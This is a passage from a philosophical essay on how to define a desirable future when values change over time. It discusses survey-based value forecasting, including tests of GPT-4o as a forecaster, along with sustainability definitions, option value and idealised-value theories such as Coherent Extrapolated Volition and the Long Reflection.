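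Neither text calls on anyone to represent later people's values. The Welsh Act refers to needs, and the Declaration to needs and interests. This is sensible because, as Kavka argued, basic needs are easier to foresee than values. But it also means that these offices provide no evidence about $V_F$. If a commissioner persuades a council to repair a reservoir, the council may have acted because it cares about later people or because the law required it to.

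An official who represents future generations also has to know who they are, and Knudsen and colleagues find that laws and policy documents are vague about this. A "generation" may be everyone born within certain years or everyone who is a certain age at a given time. By the second definition, the pensioners of 2070 are a future generation, although many of them are alive today and could speak for themselves. It is also unclear whether future generations include people in other countries. When Finnish officials apply their constitution's right to a safe environment to future generations, they presumably mean future Finns, whereas philosophers usually mean future people everywhere.

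Vagueness leaves room for the stand-in's own opinions. Knudsen and colleagues observe that a government could invoke future generations to put economic growth first, so that later people inherit a strong economy, or to protect the environment at the expense of growth. It could also cite them to justify spending less on welfare or foreign aid now. They fear that officials will treat later people as an extension of "us" and so use them to justify the status quo. Their worry is reasonable, because an official who has to choose between houses and dunes cannot do so from the word "needs" alone and will have to decide which matters more.

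The Welsh Act makes some of these choices in advance by setting seven well-being goals. Several of them, such as a healthier Wales, concern things that people will probably need in any century. But one goal includes a thriving Welsh language, which people don't need in the way they need health. Legislators included it because many people in Wales value the language now. If the policy succeeds, more children will grow up speaking Welsh and will probably be glad that the language was kept alive, so this future is self-endorsing. A commissioner who cited their gratitude today as the wish of future generations would be predicting that the policy will work.

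## Forecasting values from records of past change

A stand-in for future people has to guess what they will value. Surveys offer a less personal method, because polling organisations in some countries have asked the same questions about right and wrong for about fifty years. If the answers have changed in a regular way, a forecaster can extend the pattern and check the forecast against the next survey. Rescher's expert forecasts of the 1960s gave no amounts and were hard to score, but a forecast that 51 per cent of a town will want a wild bay in ten years can be scored by how close it is to the actual figure.

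### How values shift when nobody changes their mind

A society's values can change even if each person keeps the same values for life, because older people die and younger people with different values take their place. Social scientists call this cohort replacement, where a cohort is the people born within the same few years.

Suppose a town's adults fall into six age groups of equal size, each covering ten years, and a survey asks them whether the bay should stay wild. The table shows the share who say yes today and two forecasts for ten years from now.

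| Age group | Today | In ten years, if people keep their values | In ten years, if values change with age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oldest | 30% | 36% | 30% |
| Fifth | 36% | 42% | 36% |
| Fourth | 42% | 48% | 42% |
| Third | 48% | 54% | 48% |
| Second | 54% | 60% | 54% |
| Youngest | 60% | 66% | 60% |
| **Average** | **45%** | **51%** | **45%** |

In the first forecast, everyone moves up one row without changing their mind. The oldest group has died, and a new group has entered at 66 per cent, six points above the group before it. In the second forecast, people care less about wildness as they grow older. Those now at 60 per cent fall to 54 in the next age group, newcomers start at 60 like the youngest adults today, and the town's results never change. Both explanations fit today's survey perfectly, but after thirty years their forecasts would be 18 points apart.

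A second survey might not show whether people keep their values or change them with age. Suppose they keep them, but the second survey takes place during a housing shortage that lowers support for the wild bay by six points in every group. The results would be 30, 36, 42, 48, 54 and 60 per cent again, as if people changed with age. An influence that affects everybody at one time is a period effect, and researchers need many surveys, from good years and bad, to separate it from the effects of age.

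The example also shows how soon the method runs out of information. In ten years, people who have already answered the survey will make up five of the six groups. If they keep their values and a share $u$ of the newcomers want a wild bay, the average in per cent will be

$$\frac{36+42+48+54+60+u}{6} = 40 + \frac{u}{6},$$

which lies between 40 and about 57 whatever the newcomers think. After thirty years the average will be $27 + u/2$, if $u$ now stands for all the newcomers, and it could be anywhere from 27 to 77. After sixty years it will simply be $u$. Nobody who has ever answered a survey is likely to be alive in 2150, so a forecast for that year needs a theory of how newcomers get their values.

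### Inglehart's forecast

The American political scientist Ronald Inglehart proposed such a theory in 1971, using 1970 surveys from Britain, France, West Germany, Italy, Belgium and the Netherlands that asked people which goals mattered most. Inglehart called people materialists if they put economic and physical security first, by choosing goals such as stable prices and public order. Post-materialists chose goals such as free speech and more say in government decisions. Among people aged 65 and over, there were more than twelve materialists for every post-materialist, while among those under 25, post-materialists slightly outnumbered materialists.

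In *Changing Values among Western Publics from 1970 to 2006*, Inglehart (2008) explains that he relied on two hypotheses. The scarcity hypothesis is that people give priority to their most urgent needs, so they care more about self-expression once they can take survival for granted. The socialisation hypothesis is that people's basic values largely reflect the conditions in which they grew up, and change little afterwards. Europeans who grew up in the prosperity after the Second World War should therefore have stayed less materialist than their parents. According to *After Postmaterialism*, critics replied that young people naturally like free speech and participation, and would come to share their elders' priorities as they matured. In that case, the values of society as a whole would not change.

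The surveys that followed, up to 2006, supported Inglehart. All cohorts became more materialist in bad times, particularly when inflation was high, but returned to their former level afterwards. Over the whole period, they did not become more materialist with age. In the six countries, materialists outnumbered post-materialists by four to one in 1970, but by 2006 post-materialists slightly outnumbered materialists. In the United States, materialists outnumbered post-materialists by three to one in the early 1970s, but by 2006 post-materialists outnumbered materialists by two to one.

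This is an impressive result over more than a generation, though it is a single forecast for a few similar countries, and the forecaster scored it himself. He was also cautious in 1971, writing only that a transformation "may be taking place". But he did commit to a direction and a mechanism when his critics expected no change.

The shift then slowed. Europeans born between 1966 and 1985 were no more post-materialist than those born in the twenty years before them, and perhaps slightly less. Inglehart blames rising inequality, youth unemployment and cuts to the welfare state, which meant the young no longer grew up feeling more secure than their elders had. His theory allows for this, but someone who had extended the earlier trend would have expected the young to be more post-materialist than their elders. To use the theory for a long forecast, a planner has to know how secure people will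 feel decades from now, which may be no easier to forecast than their values.

Cohort replacement also explains only part of the change in other values. In 1981, 44 per cent of people in five of the countries said homosexuality was never justifiable. The figure was 75 per cent among those aged 65 and over and 34 per cent among those aged 18 to 24. By 2006 it was 21 per cent for all adults. Suppose half the adults of 2006 had already been adults in 1981 and had kept their views. Even if that half had been as tolerant as the youngest adults of 1981, 34 per cent of them, or 17 per cent of all adults, would still have said "never". For the overall figure to be 21 per cent, only about 8 per cent of the younger half could have said it. It is more likely that many people changed their minds, and Inglehart agrees that replacement was not the only cause.

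### Predicting one country from others

In their 2005 article *Exploring the Unknown*, Inglehart and Welzel tried to predict the values of countries. They placed each country on two scales. One runs from traditional values, such as religion and deference to authority, to secular ones. The other runs from an emphasis on survival to one on self-expression. They predicted a country's position from its income per person five years earlier, the share of its workers in industry or services, its years under communist rule, and its cultural zone, such as Protestant Europe or Latin America.

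Both scales run from about −2 to +2. For twelve countries new to the survey, the average error was about 0.35 (the article gives both 0.34 and 0.36). Guessing the average of all countries for each one would have given an error of 0.99. Some predictions were much worse. The formula predicted a self-expression score of 1.21 for Sweden, but Swedish answers gave 2.22.

Inglehart and Welzel acknowledge that they already had the results when they made these predictions. They also seem to have estimated the formula's weights from the same 64 societies whose positions they then predicted, which would make a good fit easier to achieve. To provide a fairer test, they published predictions for about 120 countries before the surveys of 2005 and 2006. But even a correct prediction of where Sweden stands does not show how Sweden will change. For countries with earlier surveys, a guess of no change since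 the last survey would be a tougher benchmark than the world average.

In *Modernization, Culture Change and Democracy*, Hines (2006) was hopeful about this research. He suspected that most forecasters trust only population projections, and suggested that value change might become the second subject they could forecast with above-average confidence.

Data from the World Values Survey give some reason to doubt that growing wealth moves every society along the same path, so a planner in a poor country may not be able to estimate its future values by looking at a richer one. Between 1981 and 2022, the survey covered 406,185 people in the 76 countries that took part more than once. The countries' average answers moved further apart on 27 of 40 questions about values. The spread between countries grew by 141 per cent on whether homosexuality is justifiable and by 61 per cent on euthanasia. When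 first surveyed, 39 per cent of Australians and 32 per cent of Pakistanis named obedience as an important quality in a child. In the latest round, the figures were 18 and 49 per cent.

Income does not account for all of this. Between 2000 and 2020, wealth per person grew by similar amounts in Hong Kong and Canada, but acceptance of homosexuality grew faster in Canada. Teaching children hard work also became less important to Canadians and more important to people in Hong Kong. Countries in the same region have become more alike in their values, so a planner might learn more from a neighbour than from a distant country with the same income. The global divergence has slowed since its early decades, which is a reason not to project that trend forward either.

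Countries' values can move apart while changing in the same direction. *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures* reports the two findings in its title from a study of 150 norms in 90 societies. If acceptance of a practice rises from 20 to 60 per cent in one country and from 15 to 25 per cent in another, both have become more permissive, but the gap between them has grown from 5 points to 35. A forecaster who expected the second country to catch up with the first would have correctly predicted that acceptance would rise there, but overestimated it by 35 points.

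### Arguments that win converts

A trend alone gives the same forecast for the wild coast, the built-up coast and the neglected one. A planner who wants to rank them by later values has to know what causes values to change, and whether her decision will affect those causes. Strimling, Vartanova and colleagues propose that opinions change according to the kinds of argument that support them. Their theory has three steps:

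1. People of every political outlook respond to moral arguments about harm and fairness. Conservatives also respond to arguments about authority, loyalty and purity, which matter less to liberals.
2. Some positions have more support from harm and fairness than the opposite positions do.
3. When people discuss an issue, the position with this advantage therefore wins more converts than it loses.

The researchers measured this advantage by giving people a list of general arguments and asking them to tick those that justified their own position on an issue, then those that could justify the opposing one. People with different politics largely agree about which arguments support which position, even when they reject the position. The researchers then compared the advantages with 44 years of Americans' answers to the General Social Survey, which began in 1972. Positions with a larger advantage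 were more popular among liberals, and they gained support faster among both liberals and conservatives. The theory could therefore explain why Americans changed their minds quickly about gay rights but hardly at all about abortion.

A simplified model with invented numbers shows how this works. Let $p$ be the share of people who hold a position. Each year a fraction $a$ of its opponents meet a convincing argument and adopt it, while a fraction $b$ of its supporters give it up. The yearly change is

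$$a(1-p) - bp,$$

and $p$ stops changing when it reaches $a/(a+b)$. If $a$ is 0.03 and $b$ is 0.01, a position that starts with 20 per cent support gains 2.2 points in the first year and eventually settles at 75 per cent. If both are 0.02, a position with 50 per cent support stays there, although people keep changing sides.

This theory is attractive partly because researchers could apply it to issues on which opinion has not yet moved. For example, before any campaign begins, they could ask coastal residents which arguments support a ban on second homes and use the answers to predict how opinion will develop. The prediction would not be limited to a fixed period, but it would depend on the next generation responding to the same kinds of argument.

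However, the test had an important limitation, because the opinions went back to the 1970s but the researchers measured the arguments only recently. People may now find it easy to think of fairness arguments for gay rights because campaigners spent decades making them. If Americans in 1975 would have answered differently, the measured advantage is partly a result of the change it is supposed to explain. The agreement between liberals and conservatives today does not rule this out, since both have heard the same campaigns.

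Experiments can test the mechanism without this difficulty. Jansson and Strimling gave 375 people moral arguments about nine issues to see whom each kind would persuade (*Susceptibility to Moral Arguments Among Liberals and Conservatives*, 2025). Such experiments measure only the immediate effect, and opinions may change back. The mechanism also works only if people can argue freely. Strimling told Nautilus that the process "can't work unless people are actually discussing it", so a government that stopped residents from discussing the ruined harbour could prevent the better-supported view from spreading.

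### Families of different sizes

Newcomers' values also depend on which families they come from. Suppose a hundred families have one child each and another hundred have three. If 40 per cent of the only children oppose some reform and 60 per cent of the others do, the average across families is 50 per cent. But there are 300 children from large families and 100 from small ones, so opposition in the new generation is

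$$\frac{100 \times 0.40 + 300 \times 0.60}{400} = 55 \text{ per cent}.$$

Vogl and Freese (2020), in *Differential fertility makes society more conservative on family values*, applied this reasoning to 12,017 American adults who answered the General Social Survey between 2004 and 2018. Each additional sibling was associated with an increase of 2.6 percentage points in opposition to abortion on request and 2.3 points in opposition to same-sex marriage. Vogl and Freese then weighted each person from a family of $k$ children by $1/k$, so that every family counted equally.

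| Opposition to | Actual share | Share if every family counted equally | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion on request | 57% | 53% | 3.6 points |
| Same-sex marriage | 41% | 38% | 3.0 points |

Large families tend to be more religious and less educated, and adjusting for both removes at least 70 per cent of the association between having more siblings and being conservative. Vogl and Freese do not claim that siblings themselves make people conservative. But a population forecast does not depend on which feature of the family is responsible, provided that children continue to resemble their parents. The pattern also extends beyond the United States. In *Demography leads to more conservative European societies*, Fieder and Huber found that conservatives have more children in most of the countries they examined.

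Family size has a small effect compared with the shifts that can occur when people change their minds. American opposition to same-sex marriage fell from 58 to 25 per cent between 2004 and 2018, about ten times the three points that family size added. Those few points mattered more on abortion, where opinion was nearly stable. A forecaster should therefore pay most attention to birth rates on issues where neither side is winning the argument. The coastal planner could herself influence the mix of family sizes, since new houses might attract large families and a wild bay might attract childless walkers.

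### Forecasts by language models

Language models, the artificial intelligence systems that generate text, offer a way to forecast without a stated theory. In experiments that began in 2024, the researcher Max Ghenis gave the model GPT-4o past results of the General Social Survey up to 2021 and asked for the percentages in 2024. The model's training data ended in October 2023, before the 2024 survey. Society in Silico's *Simulating Values*, his book chapter on the project, gives these average errors:

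| Method | Average error |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4.8 points |
| Extending the past trend in a straight line | 7.2 points |
| Guessing the average of past surveys | 10.6 points |

The model beat the weakest baseline by a factor of 2.2, which the chapter reports as its margin over the baselines in general. It beat the straight-line forecast by a factor of 1.5. The comparison leaves out the forecast that every answer will stay the same as in the last survey, which is often hard to beat over three years.

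Ghenis (2026), in *Can Language Models Forecast Human Value Evolution?*, used an older model to forecast a longer period, from 2010 to 2024. The model's average error over 16 questions was 6.4 points, compared with 9.2 for assuming no change. But its training data ran to September 2021, so the data may have included reports of most of the changes it was forecasting.

The worst failure was on a question about sex between adults of the same sex. The share of Americans who said it was "not wrong at all" had risen to 62 per cent by 2021. GPT-4o predicted 69 per cent for 2024, with a range of 66 to 72, but the result was about 55. It is unclear how sudden the fall was, because Ghenis gives the 2022 figure as 72 per cent in the chapter and 61 in the preprint. By the preprint's figures, acceptance fell by 7 to 10 points in every age group between 2021 and 2024, with one of the largest falls among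 people under 30. Cohort replacement cannot explain this, so either many people changed their minds or the survey's move from home interviews to web forms changed how they answered.

GPT-4o is an old model, and a current one might do better. But the training data of newer models usually includes more of the survey results, so a fair test has to wait for surveys that come after their training. Other studies have mostly tested whether language models can reproduce present opinion. Abels, Fernandez Domingos and colleagues (2026) describe even that ability as limited when the answers come from different cultures. Ghenis has used GPT-4o to forecast American answers as far ahead as 2100, but nobody can yet say how accurate those forecasts are.

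### Answers and values

Inglehart's is the only one of these forecasts made long before its test, which came about 35 years later. The clean test of GPT-4o covered three years. Strimling and his colleagues explained 44 years of opinion, but only after the fact. A plan for the coast of 2150 has to cover more than a century, and no method has a track record over that long a period.

These forecasts also predict answers to survey questions, which can change while values stay the same. Suppose a woman thinks the government should spend 5 per cent of its budget on protecting nature. She will tell an interviewer that it spends too little if it spends 3 per cent, and too much if it later spends 6 per cent, even though she values nature as much as before. Four of the sixteen questions in Ghenis's longer test ask whether government spending is too low. Two others ask whether people can be trusted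 and whether they try to be fair, which measures beliefs about other people more than values.

Inglehart's questions come closer to measuring values because they make people choose between goals. But a materialist answer during high inflation may reflect an immediate worry, and in his own surveys such answers became less common once prices settled. Following the same cohorts for decades helps to separate lasting priorities from passing worries. Forecasters usually cannot do this for new concerns because the early data don't exist. For example, they have no fifty-year trend in support for a right to be forgotten on the internet, since nobody asked Americans about it in 1972.

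Values can also change while people's answers stay the same, as Danaher's map of freedom showed, so a forecaster could miss the change. Making people choose, for instance between lower rents and an empty bay, would reveal some of these changes, but their answers could also change because rents did.

### Why an accurate forecast is not an endorsement

Even if these problems were solved, a reliable forecast of later values would not show that those values are good. Someone in 1925 could have correctly predicted that hatred of Jews would grow in Germany, but being right would not have justified the hatred.

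If a view spreads because its holders have more children, its spread is no evidence that it is right. Nor is a drop in acceptance evidence about what is right if it comes from moving a survey to the web. If the majority's answer determined what was good, a relationship could have become worse between 2021 and 2024 because people filled in a form instead of speaking to an interviewer.

Inglehart's explanation is harder to assess. People who grew up safe may judge more clearly because fear does not distract them, or they may undervalue order because they have never lived without it. Strimling's explanation gives the most support to later opinion, because on his account people change their minds in response to moral arguments. If arguments about harm and fairness are usually better guides to what is right than arguments about authority or purity, the views that win may tend to be better. Many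 liberals would accept that condition, but a traditional believer might say that later generations will merely have stopped recognizing half of morality. The polling data cannot settle that dispute, since both sides would predict the same trend.

In his chapter, Ghenis proposes using forecasts of what people would value after long reflection as a target for AI systems, although in his preprint he denies that forecasts have moral authority of their own. The proposal also assumes that trends in survey answers indicate where reflection would lead, which he does not test. People's answers changed amid elections, advertising and changing rents, and reflection may have had little to do with it.

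A planner who takes the future-values definition literally could still use accurate forecasts to rank the coasts, though publishing the forecasts might help make them come true.

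## Definitions that avoid choosing between present and future values

A planner who trusts neither today's values nor a forecast of tomorrow's may want a definition of a desirable future that depends on neither. She could require only that later people have the means to live by whatever values they hold, or that they still have important choices to make. Or she could use idealised values, meaning what people would value if they knew more and had reflected longer. Each of these definitions reduces the number of judgements she has to make about what is good, but she still has to make some.

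### Leaving people the means

In 1987 a United Nations commission chaired by Gro Harlem Brundtland published *Our Common Future*. According to the Environment & Society Portal, the commission called development sustainable if it meets present needs without compromising the ability of future generations "to meet their own needs". The word "own" allows for values to change. People in 2150 may need things that nobody needs now, and a planner can use the definition without knowing what those things are.

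She still has to decide what counts as a need. A walk on an empty beach is a need to some people and a luxury to others. If she counts only basic needs, as Kavka did, she can hardly rank the three coasts. To rank them, she has to add other needs, and she will probably add what she values herself.

In a 1991 lecture, the American economist Robert Solow argued that we owe later generations the capacity to be as well off as we are, but not any particular thing. We do not know what their tastes or technology will be, so we cannot say which resources they will want. On this view, a generation may burn its oil if it leaves behind enough machinery, knowledge and other wealth to make up for it.

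How much is enough depends on how easily one thing replaces another. Suppose a country's output is

$$Q = K^{0.6}R^{0.4},$$

where $K$ is its capital and $R$ is the quantity of natural resources it uses each year. If the next generation has half as much of $R$, output stays the same as long as $K$ grows by a factor of $2^{2/3}$, or about 1.59. If $R$ falls to a hundredth, the country needs about 22 times as much capital. That is a lot, but on this formula some amount of capital can always make up for the loss, unless $R$ falls to nothing. Fishing boats and fish do not work like this. A town with no fish cannot make up for them with any number of boats.

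Bryan Norton (1992), in *Sustainability, Human Welfare, and Ecosystem Health*, objects that definitions of this kind assume everything is replaceable. He also criticizes Brundtland's definition on this ground, because the commission attributed the limits on development to "the state of technology and social organization" rather than to nature itself. His example is the passenger pigeon, which Americans hunted to extinction. In 1900 an economist could have counted the profits from hunting as capital that would buy later generations other sources of protein. Anyone who thought the bird irreplaceable would have replied that no profit could make up for its loss.

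Norton later gave the name "Grand Simplification" to the reasoning behind Solow's kind of definition. It has three steps:

1. We do not know what later people will want.
2. Other resources or capital can replace any resource we use up.
3. So we owe later people enough wealth to get what they turn out to want, and nothing more specific.

The conclusion needs the second step, which ignorance of what people will want does not support and may even count against. If I don't know what my guest likes to eat, I can give him money for dinner, but only if I know that the shops sell what he likes. Similarly, if I know nothing about what later people will want, I don't know that their wealth will satisfy them. Solow himself did not think everything was replaceable. In a 1992 lecture, he agreed that we should preserve certain unique things for their own sake, such as Yosemite or the Lincoln Memorial.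 But then somebody has to decide which things count as unique, and the residents of the coast may want their bay included.

Norton thinks we can have obligations to the future without predicting what anybody will want. He believes it is good for the human species and its culture to continue, and infers that we should protect the natural systems they depend on. He sorts risks by how severe and how hard to reverse they are. If we fill every waste dump, later people may have to wash nappies instead of throwing them away, but we can compensate them with money or know-how. Nothing could compensate them if we burned so much fossil fuel that the planet may become uninhabitable, so a limit on burning it is not negotiable. For risks that are serious but less extreme, he suggests a "safe minimum standard", under which people protect a resource as long as they can bear the cost.

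Whether an act is wrong can also depend on how many people do it. A farmer who clears his woodlot to plant wheat does no wrong if the slope is gentle and his neighbours keep theirs, but if most farmers clear their woodlots, they may create a dust bowl. One new house in the dunes might be as harmless as one cleared woodlot.

This scheme still works well when tastes change, because people who care nothing for seabirds still need a stable climate. But to apply it, a planner must decide how bad various losses are. Norton's scale of severity includes cultural and biological impoverishment, and the loss of the last wild bay might count as both or as a mere inconvenience. The planner must also decide what cost is "bearable", and someone who loves the bay will set that limit higher than someone who needs a house.

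Norton wanted communities to settle such questions in public. *The evolution of preferences* (1998), which he wrote with the economists Costanza and Bishop, describes a two-tier procedure. In the reflective tier, people discuss what they value and may change their minds, decide what sort of problem they face, and choose a rule for dealing with it, such as cost-benefit analysis or the safe minimum standard. In the action tier, officials apply the rule. If the results are unwelcome, everyone returns to the reflective tier to reconsider the rule or the values behind it.

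Critics of such procedures fear that whoever runs them will manipulate people's preferences. Norton and colleagues answer that advertisers and others already do this every day, and that it is better to shape preferences openly and democratically than secretly. This is a fair reply to someone who thinks that preferences form by themselves, but it does not help later generations, who are absent from the discussion. They can hold their own discussions, but the bay may be gone by then.

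The political philosopher Brian Barry asked what exactly we should sustain, and considered three answers. A teaching outline of his essay, *Brian Barry, Sustainability and Intergenerational Justice*, sets them out:

- **Their ability to satisfy their wants.** Barry rejected this because people might learn to enjoy walking on artificial turf among plastic trees while electronic birds sang. He thought that something horrible would have happened to them.
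- **Their chance of a good life as we conceive it.** He rejected this too. Forming one's own idea of a good life is essential to being human, so it would be presumptuous to choose for them.
- **Their opportunity to live good lives as they conceive them.** Barry accepted this answer.

Barry concluded that we must leave conditions that can support many different ideas of a good life, since we cannot imagine in detail which ideas later people will hold. All of these ideas require meeting certain vital interests, including nutrition, clean water, housing, health care and education. Later people are responsible for how they use the opportunity we leave them. If they waste it on a "gigantic spree", they wrong their own successors, but we have met our obligation. Barry also held them responsible for the size of their population. Justice requires us to leave a population of the present size the chance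 to live as well as we do, and if later people double that population, they must bear the consequences.

Barry's rejection of plastic trees is hard to reconcile with his respect for other people's ideas of a good life. If later people sincerely think that life among electronic birds is good, he seems committed to letting them have it. Yet he also insisted on leaving them mountains that nobody has mined or covered with ski slopes. He could say that real trees keep more ways of living possible, because people can replace a forest with plastic but may be unable to get the forest back. That argument is about choice rather than nature, though, and I doubt it is all he meant by "horrible".

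The range of ways of life open to later people is hard to measure. A built-up coast might allow people to live as shopkeepers, surfers, pensioners or musicians, while a wild coast might suit a few hermits and ornithologists. A planner who counts every occupation as a way of life would favour the built-up coast, but one who counts only deep differences, such as living with nature or apart from it, may favour the wild coast because there are already so many towns. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intergenerational Justice* warns that the present generation may reduce later people's options to "an inadequate range", but judging adequacy also requires a standard.

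### Keeping options open

A planner might look at one irreversible decision at a time instead of measuring a whole range of lives. *Valuing the Environment* describes how the law professor Edith Brown Weiss made the "conservation of options" a main principle of fairness between generations. She thought we should not try to predict what later people will need. A resource may run out before anyone discovers its best use. One of her examples is natural gas that contains helium, since conserving the existing supply may be much cheaper than developing substitutes later.

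Economists can calculate what such an option is worth. Suppose a town owns an old forest, which it can either use up now for a benefit of 6 or keep. With probability $p$, later people will prize the forest, and it will be worth 10 to them standing. Otherwise it will be worth nothing standing, but they could use it up for a benefit of 4 if the town has not forbidden this.

| Decision | Later people prize it | Later people do not | Expected value |
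|---|---|---|---|
| Use the forest up now | 6 | 6 | $6$ |
| Keep it and let later people use it up | 10 | 4 | $10p + 4(1-p) = 4 + 6p$ |
| Keep it and forbid its use | 10 | 0 | $10p$ |

If later people can choose whether to use the forest, keeping it is better than using it up now when $4 + 6p > 6$, or $p > 1/3$. If the town forbids its use, keeping it is better only when $10p > 6$, or $p > 0.6$. At $p = 0.5$, keeping the forest is worth 7 with the choice and 5 without it, compared with 6 for using it up now. A planner who is quite unsure what later people will value should therefore keep the forest and let them decide whether to use it.

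Keeping the forest with the freedom to decide later is worth $4(1-p)$ more than keeping it under a permanent ban. When $p$ is 0.5, the difference is 2, which is also the gain from learning what later people value before deciding. Economists call this gain from learning quasi-option value. The OECD distinguishes it from option value, which arises only when people dislike risk and can be negative. Quasi-option value also exists for people who are indifferent to risk, so the town can have a reason to keep its forest even if its people are not cautious.

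The later choice is less attractive to someone who wants the forest to survive. If each generation has an independent 0.8 probability of valuing the forest, and any generation that doesn't value it will use it up, the chance that it lasts ten generations is $0.8^{10}$, or about 11 per cent. A ban would protect it better, but would also bind people who had good reason to want the land. The planner has to decide whether the forest is valuable chiefly for the choices it gives people. In *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, Sunstein (2008) says irreversible harm can mean either a loss of flexibility, which the table measures, or a distinctive kind of loss that makes some environmental harms different from others. In the second sense, a generation that cuts down the forest has done more than use up an option, even if nobody afterwards wants the forest.

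### When preferences may go either way

The forest example has only two periods, and the forest is either kept or used up. Beltratti, Chichilnisky and Heal (1998), in *Uncertain Future Preferences and Conservation*, study the more general case where society can use a resource gradually over an unlimited time. They observe that later people may value nature more than we do because they understand their relation to it better, or less because they live in a more synthetic world and like it. They show that this uncertainty does not always favour conservation.

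They first consider a resource such as oil, which is useful only when people consume it. At some unknown date, the value of consuming it will rise by a factor of $1 + \alpha$ with probability $q$, or fall by a factor of $1 - \beta$ with probability $1 - q$. The expected factor is

$$\Gamma = q(1+\alpha) + (1-q)(1-\beta).$$

If $\Gamma$ is 1, the possible rise and fall balance, and society should use the oil exactly as if preferences would never change. It should save more only if the possible rise outweighs the possible fall.

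A simplified version with two periods makes this easier to see. A country has 100 barrels of oil, uses $c$ of them now and leaves the rest. The value of using $c$ barrels today is $\ln c$, and later people's value is $m \ln(100 - c)$, where $m$ is unknown. The country does best to use

$$c = \frac{100}{1 + \Gamma}$$

barrels now, where $\Gamma$ is the expected value of $m$. If $m$ is equally likely to be 0.5 or 1.5, then $\Gamma$ is 1 and the country uses 50 barrels, just as it would if $m$ were certain to be 1. If $m$ is equally likely to be 0.5 or 2, then $\Gamma$ is 1.25 and the country uses only about 44.

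Uncertainty about what later people will value is a reason to keep an option open only if people with different values would use the option differently. This is why being unsure was a reason to wait in the forest example but is not in the oil example. Later people will keep the forest if they prize it and use it up if they don't. They will burn whatever oil is left whether they value it a little or a lot, so learning their preferences would not change what anyone does.

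Beltratti and colleagues then turn to an asset that is also valuable while it stands, such as a forest or a landscape. In this case, society should preserve some of it forever, even if preferences never change. If there is a small chance that people will come to value the asset more, society should keep less of it before the change than it would if preferences were fixed. If the chance is large, it should keep more. The three economists suspect that the freedom to consume the asset later makes society more willing to conserve it now, as the fallback value of 4 does in the forest example, but they could not prove this.

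They also suggest that a government could apply the result by taxing consumption of an asset. Private owners who ignore later preferences will use the asset too fast whenever its value is likely enough to rise, and the tax could slow them to the right rate. An earlier report, *Option and Non-Use Values of Environmental Assets* (1992), goes further and claims that uncertainty about future preferences can provide powerful motives for conservation. It adds that, under certain conditions, accounting for this uncertainty has the same effect as lowering the discount rate on future benefits.

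All these calculations assume that society's choices don't affect how its preferences change. In the forest example, $p$ stays the same whatever the town does. But children who walk in a forest every week are more likely to prize it than children who see it from behind a fence. Suppose $p$ is 0.5 if the town does nothing special, 0.8 if it builds footpaths and takes schools there, and 0.2 if it shuts everyone out. Keeping the forest and choosing later is then worth 7, 8.8 or 5.2 respectively, compared with 6 for using it up. An official who wants the timber could therefore shut people out first, then use the calculation to justify cutting down the forest. An honest official should ask how likely people are to prize the forest if they grow up beside it, which she can't learn from a survey in a treeless city.

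Comparing the numbers in the table also involves an unstated choice about whose values count. The 6 is a benefit to people now, and the 10 and the 4 are benefits to later people. If the town gives later benefits half weight, keeping the forest is worth at most 5, so the town should use it up even if it is certain that later people will prize it. The planner also cannot keep every option, as the choice between an empty bay and a settled town showed. To decide which option matters more, she has to ask what people might want to do with each one and how good that would be.

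### What people would value after reflection

The remaining approach accepts that a desirable future depends on somebody's values, but corrects those values before relying on them. Philosophers call the simplest version an ideal-adviser theory. According to Peter Railton, what is good for a person is what a fully informed and rational version of her would want her actual self to want. In his 1986 example, a traveller called Lonnie feels ill and longs for milk, unaware that he is dehydrated and that milk will make him worse. A version of Lonnie who knew this would want him to want water or another clear drink.

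A planner could similarly ask what advice each coast's residents would get from better-informed versions of themselves. The girl who grew up beside the ruined harbour would have an adviser who knew what a sound harbour is like. The adviser might still recommend the ruins, but not out of ignorance. Under this approach, a change in values counts if it would survive better knowledge, so changes caused by a passing fashion or a successful lie do not count.

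David Sobel questioned in 1994 whether anyone could be such an adviser. To compare a life by the sea with a life in the city, the adviser must know what each is like from the inside. If she lives one and then the other, her memories of the first will affect how she experiences the second, and she might give different advice if she had lived them in the opposite order. If she forgets each life before beginning the next, it is unclear how she can compare them at the end. She might also see an ordinary person's life as we would see our own after severe brain damage and conclude that it was not worth living, which would make her a poor adviser.

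Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence, extended the idea from one person to humanity in 2004. He was considering what goal to give an AI far more capable than people, and thought its programmers had no right to impose their values on everyone else. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* he proposed that the AI should work out what humanity would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and had grown up closer together. The AI would act on these wishes only where they agreed. Yudkowsky hoped this would give people with opposed values no reason to fight over the program.

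He distinguished volition from what people say they want with a case about two boxes. Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond. If the diamond is in box B and he wants nothing else from either box, his volition is to have box B. For harder cases Yudkowsky named three ways in which an extrapolation can become unreliable:

- **Spread** is how unpredictable the person's later wishes are. Two equally plausible courses of reflection might lead her to opposite views about the bay.
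- **Muddle** is how far those wishes conflict with each other.
- **Distance** is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as she is now.

Agreement depends on how strong and clear people's wishes are, as well as how many people hold them. A strong, clear wish held by 10 per cent of people could outweigh a weak, muddled one held by 60 per cent. So a small group that would, on reflection, be horrified by the neglected coast might prevent the AI from bringing it about. But someone has to decide how strong a minority's wish must be before Yudkowsky's procedure begins, so the procedure itself cannot make that decision. He also starts from people living now. Later people count only through the concern that reflective versions of us would have for them, so the proposal is a present-values definition that uses idealised values instead of actual ones.

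In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord suggests that humanity should first reduce the risk of catastrophe to a low level, then enter a Long Reflection to work out for itself what kind of future would be best, and only then commit to one. In the meantime it should avoid irreversible steps. Ord would prefer humanity to reach the true answer, if moral questions have true answers, and otherwise the answer that people would converge on after ideal reflection. He concedes that some disputes may have no resolution, in which case he would look for the best compromise between the remaining views.

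A Long Reflection would respond to new arguments in a way that a survey cannot, but it would not be neutral. If it took centuries, several generations would be born during it, and their schooling would influence its conclusions. The town also could not postpone decisions about its coast for that long, because the sea would keep rising and families would keep needing homes. The economist Robin Hanson objected in 2021 that only a strong world authority could stop everybody from making irreversible changes for so long, and that this authority might never give up its power. Ord's proposal may require less than Hanson fears, since people could go on making ordinary decisions, but somebody would have to determine which decisions counted as ordinary.

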